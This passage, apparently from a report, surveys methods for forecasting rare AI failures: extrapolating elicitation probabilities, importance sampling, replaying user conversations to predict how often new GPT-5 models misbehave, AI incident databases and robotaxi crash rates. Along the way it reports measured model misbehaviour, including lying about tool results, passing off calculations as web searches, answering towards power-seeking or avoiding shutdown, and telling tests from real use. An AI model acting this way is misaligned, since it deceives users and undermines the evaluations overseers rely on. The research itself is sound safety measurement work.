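where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores by least squares. Setting S to 1/n then gives the forecast score of the one-in-n query, −(log n + b)/a. Each tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to the score, which means that it multiplies −log p by the same fraction.

Suppose a test finds that the one-in-100 query has p = 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has p = 10⁻⁴. −ln p is a third smaller for the second query than for the first, and extending the line means assuming that −ln p will shrink by a third of its current value with every further factor of ten.

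| Query | −ln p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| One in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Extending the line magnifies small errors in the test. If the test had put the one-in-1,000 query at half its true probability, the last forecast would be 0.6% instead of 1.7%.

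Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities in this way, including the worst-query risk and the behaviour frequency. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, about 1.7% for 100,000 queries in the example. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, this frequency is about one query in 2.6 million.

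The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad reply when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In the example, the chance of at least one bad reply across 100,000 queries is about 12%. This is much higher than the worst-query risk because the lower probabilities of many other queries add up. If the tester had asked each of the 1,000 test queries only once, the chance of seeing a bad reply would have been about 0.1%.

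### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 chemical and biological topics. They split the requests into small evaluation sets and larger sets that simulated deployment. Measuring a probability of one in a million by sampling takes millions of replies to a single query. For most tests they therefore calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

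The researchers used evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast worst-query risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They compared these forecasts with those from a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

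| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most forecasts were therefore fairly close, but some were far off, and a developer can't tell in advance which kind it has. Forecasts were more accurate with larger evaluation sets. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

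The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the line tended to overestimate the risk in these tests.

A model can give the same information in many different words, so one fixed sentence is only a stand-in for harm. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale word. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, but with so few samples they could only detect elicitation probabilities of about one in 500 or more, so the forecasts had much less room to be wrong.

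The researchers also tested forecasts of actions that nobody had asked for. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. On questions where no instructions in the evaluation set had made the bad answer more likely than not, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. The method's advantage was modest on these questions, which are the ones for which a developer would need a forecast.

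The models in these experiments are now several generations old. The evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query. They note that attackers may adapt to the model and ordinary users may find new uses for it. The deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running all of them.

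### Bent lines and missing kinds of query

The forecast can fail even when the source of the queries stays the same. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), it assumes that the line stays straight up to deployment scale and that the test includes the kinds of query that turn out to be worst.

The error in these forecasts has several causes. Chance affects which queries land in the test, and when the forecast comes from a line fitted to ten points, this makes it too high on average. If the true relationship is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test is missing a dangerous kind of query, the forecast will be too low. For example, if one message in 100 million belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a test of a million messages will probably contain none, while ten billion messages in deployment will contain about 100. Fitting a better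 curve to the test scores may not help, since the scores of common queries may contain no information about the rare kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They chose messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one example, which they picked because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

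This is a worrying contrast with Jones and colleagues' tests, where forecasts tended to err on the side of caution. One plausible explanation is that real messages vary more than requests written by one model from one set of instructions. The behaviour and the models also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how often a forecast for a leading model would be too low.

Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large mock deployment, extrapolate from the test to the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They tried this on a small model instructed to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the messages were of a kind especially good at extracting it, so a test of 44 messages usually contained none of these and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. This training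 cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen before. Ordinary safety training, a statistical correction to the forecast, and the two combined each cut it less than sixfold.

A model could also become more predictable by misbehaving consistently. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out their safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a query's risk score.

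On the toxic WildChat messages, they used a gentler version of the method, meant to change the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error about threefold and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of messages. The largest models they trained had 8 billion parameters. The method also needs deployment-sized sets of queries during training, so it is most useful to a developer who expects to make many later forecasts from small tests.

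### Measuring one query's probability

Extrapolation starts from measured elicitation probabilities, and low ones take many samples to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five openly available models, 10,000 times each. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but it answered 74.0% harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts.

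Their cheaper way of measuring these probabilities is importance sampling, which draws replies from a modified copy of the model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the modification. If the original model gives reply x with probability P(x) and the copy gives it with probability Q(x), the estimate from k replies is

p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the copy gives 50 harmful replies out of 500, and each is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a reply, and the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful reply at all.

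Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with ten to twenty times fewer replies. They then had another model reword the questions without trying to deceive, which often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. For one question, the estimate rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the next user who asks the same thing in different words will get a harmless reply.

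They also used these probabilities, instead of the fixed sentence Jones and colleagues had relied on, to forecast the worst-query risk on new wordings. Estimates from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings predicted the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first. A random split also puts different wordings of the same question in both groups, so the number of independent questions was closer to 309 than to 7,725.

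Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate without any sign of the error in the sampled replies. Suppose the original model produces two kinds of harmful reply equally often, but the copy almost never produces one of them. Most estimates will then be about half the true value. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by training the copy to make the event more common while limiting how far it departs from the original.

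They chose more than 300 test events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently, some as low as one in a billion. The events included the appearance of particular tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time). For token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. On GPT-2 Small, the older of their two models, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, using 128 samples per estimate. This is the most thorough check of such small probabilities, but the larger model had only 2.6 billion parameters and the events were much simpler than real harms.

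Other methods do not need a modified copy of the model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues use one from statistical physics. They start with a completed text, cut it at some point and let the model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the change by a rule that favours texts with more extreme values of a chosen measure. They repeat this many times, varying how strongly the rule favours extreme values, then combine the samples mathematically and remove the bias the rule introduced.

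Dorman and colleagues applied the method to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, always starting from the same opening words, and looked for stories that were extremely hard to read. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, eight million generated texts were enough to study events with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion, which is too rare to check by direct sampling. When the researchers doubled the length of their runs, some of the estimates for the rarest events changed substantially, and they claim only that these estimates are likely to be of the right order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events and found that it never reached any with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

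Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the original model. Their method periodically pauses generation and devotes more of the remaining computation to the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

### Estimating tails from outside

Outside researchers usually can't modify a company's model or see its internal probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only sending the model prompts and reading its replies. The method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into several more common ones, much as one could estimate the chance of a very high flood from the chance of a moderate flood and the chance that a moderate flood becomes a very high one.

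Their main behaviour was running on for 20,000 tokens or more, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 878 tokens. They generated new prompts similar to the ones behind those replies, keeping only prompts whose replies also passed 878 tokens, and the longest tenth of this group passed 1,719. The next threshold was 8,118, and about a third of the replies beyond it reached 20,000. Multiplying the fractions gives

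0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335.

This took 3,700 replies, and ordinary sampling would have found only about one such case in that many. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting was 1.3%.

Eshra and colleagues describe these figures as controlled reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. They build their prompts by picking random points in a smaller model's internal map of tokens and taking the nearest tokens. Using a different small model for this step changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. The method agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases where they compared the two, but they do not claim that it is accurate for much rarer events.

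### What the forecasts assume

The methods differ mainly in where the chance comes from and in what a researcher must be able to do with the model.

| Work | What varies | What the researcher needs | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries from one source | Elicitation probabilities for the test queries | The top scores stay on a line, and no important kind of query is missing |
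| Schwarzer and Niekum | Queries from one source | The ability to train the model on large sets of queries | Later queries resemble those used in training |
| Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Replies to one query | The model's weights | The modified copy produces every important form of the event |
| Dorman and colleagues | Replies to one query | The ability to restart a reply partway through | A graded measure leads towards the event, and the runs are long enough |
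| Liu and colleagues | Replies to one query | The ability to continue unfinished replies | Unfinished replies show whether the event is getting closer |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | Prompts and replies only | Severity comes in degrees, and the artificial prompts are a useful yardstick |

Some of these methods work well together. A developer could use importance sampling to measure each test query's elicitation probability and then extend the line to a larger number of queries. Both steps still require recognising the behaviour in a reply, and Angell and colleagues warn that the language models they use as judges make mistakes.

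All of these methods assume that the model does not change, or does not change after training. An elicitation probability applies to one version of a model with one set of instructions and safeguards, so a forecast extrapolated from such probabilities may no longer hold after an update or when a new use brings different kinds of query. Elicitation probabilities also do not cover failures that no query causes, such as a power failure at a data centre.

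In the invented example, the average elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million, or 0.13 bad replies per 100,000 queries. If one update in 1,000 disables a safeguard and makes 1% of replies bad, that adds one bad reply per 100,000 queries when averaged over all updates, about seven times the forecast.

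## Forecasts checked against chatbot traffic and incident records

A company that runs a popular chatbot can draw test queries from its records of what users ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such records at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in public use. They then counted how often it did. This is probably the best test so far of base-rate forecasting in a live AI service.

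### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers' method, deployment simulation, starts from recent conversations with the current model. They pick a user message at random, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. If the message is a complaint that the current model got a question about a tax form wrong, the unreleased model is given the question, the answer and the complaint, and responds to the complaint. The share of bad replies in a large sample is the forecast.

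A language model grades each reply, using fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. An automated audit also looks for kinds that nobody has defined yet. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. This makes the comparison fair, but it can hide grading mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies, the forecast and the observed rate will both be half the true rate, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

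Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests, which they may treat differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it classed at least 98.9% of the ordinary test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

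The study covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, help with violent crime and encouragement of delusions. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about tool results and claiming to work in the background. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models in the GPT-5 series. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, the newest of the four.

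The researchers included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from products that other companies build on the models. The forecasts therefore don't cover the fifty firms in the earlier example, whose products all depend on one language model.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before they looked at the results. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome, but not made entirely before release. The forecasts for two earlier models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, were made retrospectively.

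### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used "Challenging Prompts", real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave, and was available for only nine kinds of disallowed content. The other assumed that each misbehaviour would occur at the same rate as in the previous model.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. In the 13 cases that Challenging Prompts also covered, the simulation was right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

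The forecast rates were also usually close to the observed rates. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 were within a factor of two. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
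| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Lying about tools is the clearest success. It became three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate.

Across all 20 categories and three releases (60 pairs), the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some misbehaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so even a rough forecast that puts invented facts near the top and extremism near the bottom will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the GPT-5.2 rates.

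In the registered comparison, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score gives more weight to common misbehaviours, and the simulation badly underestimated the most common one, inventing facts. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 others. This is somewhat reassuring because large changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will have them.

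Data errors also affected the comparison. With the April forecasts, the simulation at first seemed slightly but not significantly better than the old rates. However, the researchers had entered 74 instead of 267.7 as the GPT-5.2 rate for inventing facts, and correcting this made the simulation slightly worse. A correction to the Challenging Prompts forecasts also reduced the simulation's advantage, which remained just significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the results.

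In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions after release. The researchers had drawn old conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

Outsiders can use the method with public conversations, but the forecasts are less accurate. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using OpenAI's own recent data. When comparing two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more often in 64% of cases.

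### The calculator-hacking forecast

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The harm is usually small, but the user may think an answer comes from a web page when it comes from a calculation. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The simulation predicted that the behaviour would become much rarer than with GPT-5.2, but the behaviour became three times as common.

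Sampling error does not explain the gap between 35.2 and 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations. OpenAI had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, in which the higher rate would produce about 70 cases and the lower rate three or four.

The forecast could have gone wrong because GPT-5.4's users asked for different things, or because the simulation differed from the live service. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own users. Switching to these conversations changed the rate in each category by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service, even though both used the same model and the same source of conversations. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

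A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because every simulated reply came from the same faulty setup. Let p be the true rate in the live service and q the rate in the simulation. With n independent replies, the average squared error of the forecast is

(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With q at 1.7 per 100,000, the standard error is about 0.9 per 100,000 for a sample of 200,000 replies and about 0.09 for a sample of 20 million. The larger sample would have made the wrong estimate look ten times more precise without reducing the gap of 33.5 between the simulation and the live service.

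The simulation is thus a shared component of all the forecasts. In GPT-5.4's eleven categories of disallowed content, eight forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. With so few categories this could be chance, but Williams and colleagues also suspect a constant bias. If they are right, the 60 pairs provide much less evidence than 60 independent forecasts would, since they come from only three releases and similar software.

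The problem is harder with agents, whose actions depend on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI can't safely test an unreleased model on live systems, so the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would produce. However, because the imitator and the judge both used GPT-5.4, the judge may miss some of the imitator's mistakes.

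### Failures that old conversations don't contain

A sample of old conversations also provides little information about very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

They suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Extreme-value extrapolation, which Jones and colleagues used in their laboratory forecasts, might also help. But neither method helps much with requests that nobody has made yet. If a new model can manage a bank account and the old one couldn't, the old conversations will contain hardly any requests to move money, so a model that handles all of them correctly could still empty a user's account soon after release.

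The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real success, in retrospect. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed that a simulation would have revealed it before release. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. They calculate that it should have found any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit never misses a kind with at least ten examples in the sample. Rarer kinds could have gone unnoticed even after release.

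### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder, a news site, applied these percentages to about 800 million weekly users and got roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

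These estimates measure how common distress is among users, not how much harm the model causes. Many of these people would be in distress even if ChatGPT did not exist, and the model may help some of them. The 0.15% could stay the same even if the model prevented half of all suicide attempts among its users, because people would still come to it with suicidal thoughts.

The percentages are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that they may change materially, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose 700 people in a million have signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 1,700 people, about 1,000 of them wrongly.

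OpenAI also estimates in the post that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in real conversations by 65% for severe mental health symptoms and for self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. The post doesn't give the rate before or after the update, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 100 bad replies a week to 35, or from 100,000 to 35,000. In a test of difficult conversations about self-harm, 91% of the replies were acceptable. It would be wrong to apply the other 9% to 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty.

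The simulation study measures the model's behaviour more directly, but its figures can't be combined with these either. It found that GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance in 32.1 replies per 100,000. The October 2025 post reported that 0.03% of messages, or 30 per 100,000, showed such reliance. Dividing the first rate by the second would suggest that the model encouraged reliance in 107% of the relevant conversations. The two rates cover different models and periods, and use different definitions.

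The distress figures are more useful as a measure of exposure. About 1.2 million people a week may talk to ChatGPT while having suicidal thoughts. A change in how the model responds to them, such as the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, reaches all of them at about the same time.

### What incident databases count

Two databases are the main public sources on harm that users or journalists have noticed. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, numbers each event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and had reached number 1828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gathers events from the news automatically and listed about 18,935 at around the same time.

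The OECD's figure is ten times higher partly because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Recent examples include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a prediction that AI will eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. The two databases therefore cover quite different things, and neither count is a failure rate.

The expected number of recorded incidents is roughly

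exposure × harm rate × share of harms that someone reports.

Booth (2026) writes in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database increased by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If the use of AI also increased by 50% a year and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, the rate of harm per use didn't change. If use instead doubled each year, that rate fell by a quarter each year. The database doesn't record how much people use each system, so we can't tell from the count alone whether the rate changed.

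The share of harms that gets reported varies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that journalists prefer surprising or controversial cases, that only a small fraction of reported incidents reach the database, and that nearly all the reports are in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. Journalists may also stop covering individual failures as AI becomes more familiar.

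Editors affect the count too. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. At least 15 are from Kosovo, because he chose to search the local press there for older cases. He warns that such clusters don't show how often harm happened. Another entry from the same period is a wrongful arrest in 2021. Atherton had logged 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 and 108 for the following three months. The database then added 210 between the end of the May–July batch and mid-November 2026. These figures don't show how much of the increase is due to more harm and how much to more searching.

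Some researchers have looked for substitutes for exposure. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) counted social media reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes, and found that these rose from 2 to 10 a day in about four months. Posts about scheming AI grew only 1.7-fold over the same period, so extra discussion explains only part of the increase. But the number of posts doesn't measure how often people use AI agents. If agent use grew fivefold, the failure rate per use may not have changed.

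*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of incidents with AI use and finds that incidents have become less frequent relative to use. Part of the index comes from the abuse that AI companies detect on their own platforms. A company that looks harder for abuse will find more of it, even if it also prevents more harm.

### Duplicate entries and shared causes

An automated monitor can also count one event several times. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor adds news articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. In November 2026, the monitor listed Australia's plan for an AI regulator as an incident because an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June. If the monitor already had an entry for the break-in, it now has two for the same harm.

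The total can even fall. It was about 17,629 on the OECD page whose newest item was from 14 September 2026, and about 17,048 on the page whose newest item was from 16 September. The OECD may be reclassifying its older entries, but whatever the cause, the drop of about 581 entries does not mean that less harm had occurred.

The opposite problem is that one entry can cover thousands of victims. In the AI Incident Database, a romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people is a single entry, as is a scam that used a fake picture of one couple's lost puppy. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The model estimated that these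 entries covered 2 conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

Six of the entries for 2025 described individual people and three described safety tests. Nearly all of the higher total therefore seems to come from the other three, which summarised broader concerns. One of these was based on OpenAI's figures for users in distress, so the search counted people who needed help as people harmed by a chatbot.

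For coincident failures, the most important feature of an incident database is how it groups events with the same cause. If a faulty model update made twenty pharmacy apps give wrong doses, an editor could record one incident or twenty. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes a "variants" category in the AI Incident Database for events that resemble an earlier incident in their causes, harms and type of system. But this category can include similar events that have separate faults and leave out quite different events that share one.

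News reports often don't name the underlying model, so the incident record may not include the shared cause. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, links each one to the company that provided the AI system and the company that used it, but not to the supplier of a component such as a general-purpose model. This omission made no difference to its results, which concern corporate disclosures, but the supplier would be the most important field in data used to estimate a beta factor.

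### Forecasts of incident counts

Other safety-critical fields regularly forecast incidents, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as still in its infancy. No published forecast of the number of AI incidents seems to have passed a test against later counts.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct the AI Incident Database for exposure, media attention and reporting delays. The 75 self-driving incidents in their data took an average of 170 days to be reported, which is a serious problem for any forecast. They had no direct measure of how much people used deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), so they used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake projects. In their analysis, deepfake incidents shifted in one direction, apparently irreversibly,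 whereas self-driving incidents went through repeated cycles of crisis and recovery. They conclude that such statistical models cannot determine risk alone, and recommend that experts use them to judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or under control.

Mengesha and colleagues also prefer a modest answer. They estimate whether harm is growing faster or slower than exposure, because a constant reporting bias cancels out when they compare one year with the next. They give no estimate when experts' figures differ by more than a factor of 100.

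One older projection is specific enough to check in principle. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projected the number of incidents and hazards up to 2030, using OECD data from January 2018 to October 2024. The monthly count in those data peaked at 844 in early 2024, and in the paper's worst case it could exceed 2,500 by 2030. The OECD totals from mid-September and 10 November 2026 imply a little over 1,000 a month.

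That number can't confirm or refute the projection, because the OECD started using language models to classify events in November 2024, one month after the data ended. It is now applying the new method to older events too. A fair test would repeat the projection with the reclassified data and compare it with later counts made the same way.

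## Crash rates and fleet-wide stoppages of robotaxis

Incident databases for chatbots rarely record how much the chatbots were used, but operators of driverless taxis, or robotaxis, know how far every car has driven. Robotaxis usually crash one at a time, at a rate that past mileage predicts fairly well. But in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, large numbers of them got stuck in the road, each time in a single evening, which no crash rate could have predicted.

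### Why crashes suit base rates

Most of the evidence on crashes comes from Waymo. American regulators require robotaxi companies to report crashes, including minor ones, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Police records and traffic estimates show how often human drivers crash in the same cities.

Robotaxi crashes come from many separate encounters. A cyclist swerving in Phoenix has no effect on a lorry turning in Los Angeles, even though the same software drives the Waymo cars that meet them. A weakness in that software will raise the crash rate, but the extra crashes will usually be spread over many days and streets, and analysts can count them.

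Waymo's successive data releases allow a rough test of whether an earlier crash rate predicts later crashes. *From the road* (2026) covers just over 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026, and its figures imply about 155 crashes with a reported injury. At that rate, the next 51 million miles would bring about 36 more. The figures to the end of June imply about 28 more, give or take five for rounding, and chance could explain the difference.

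### How many miles it takes

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far longer to count. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The American death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the cars killed nobody, the rule of three gives

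3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Estimating a death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Waymo's online safety hub reports 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and compares Waymo's rates for three more-common kinds of crash with human rates. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%. The expected number is therefore 55/0.9482, or 58, and the observed number is three. The other counts in the table come from the same calculation.

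| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The 95% Poisson interval around three events runs from 0.62 to 8.77, and dividing both limits by 58 gives the interval in the first row. The calculation treats the human rate as exact, which adds little error because people drive billions of miles in these cities. However, Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it can't get the police report in time. Three additional serious crashes would double Waymo's rate but leave it 90% below the human rate.

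### Disputes about the benchmark

The larger uncertainty is whether the human rate is the right comparison. Many human crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the number of injury crashes expected at the human rate falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's estimated reduction falls from 82% to 74%.

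The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. Waymo says it can't calculate a local rate for sober drivers because nobody records how far they drive. The age of the cars seems to matter less. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars.

Analysts also object that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The safety hub covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. It adjusts for where in each city the cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also pools many versions of the software, so the good record of older versions could hide a worse new one for some time.

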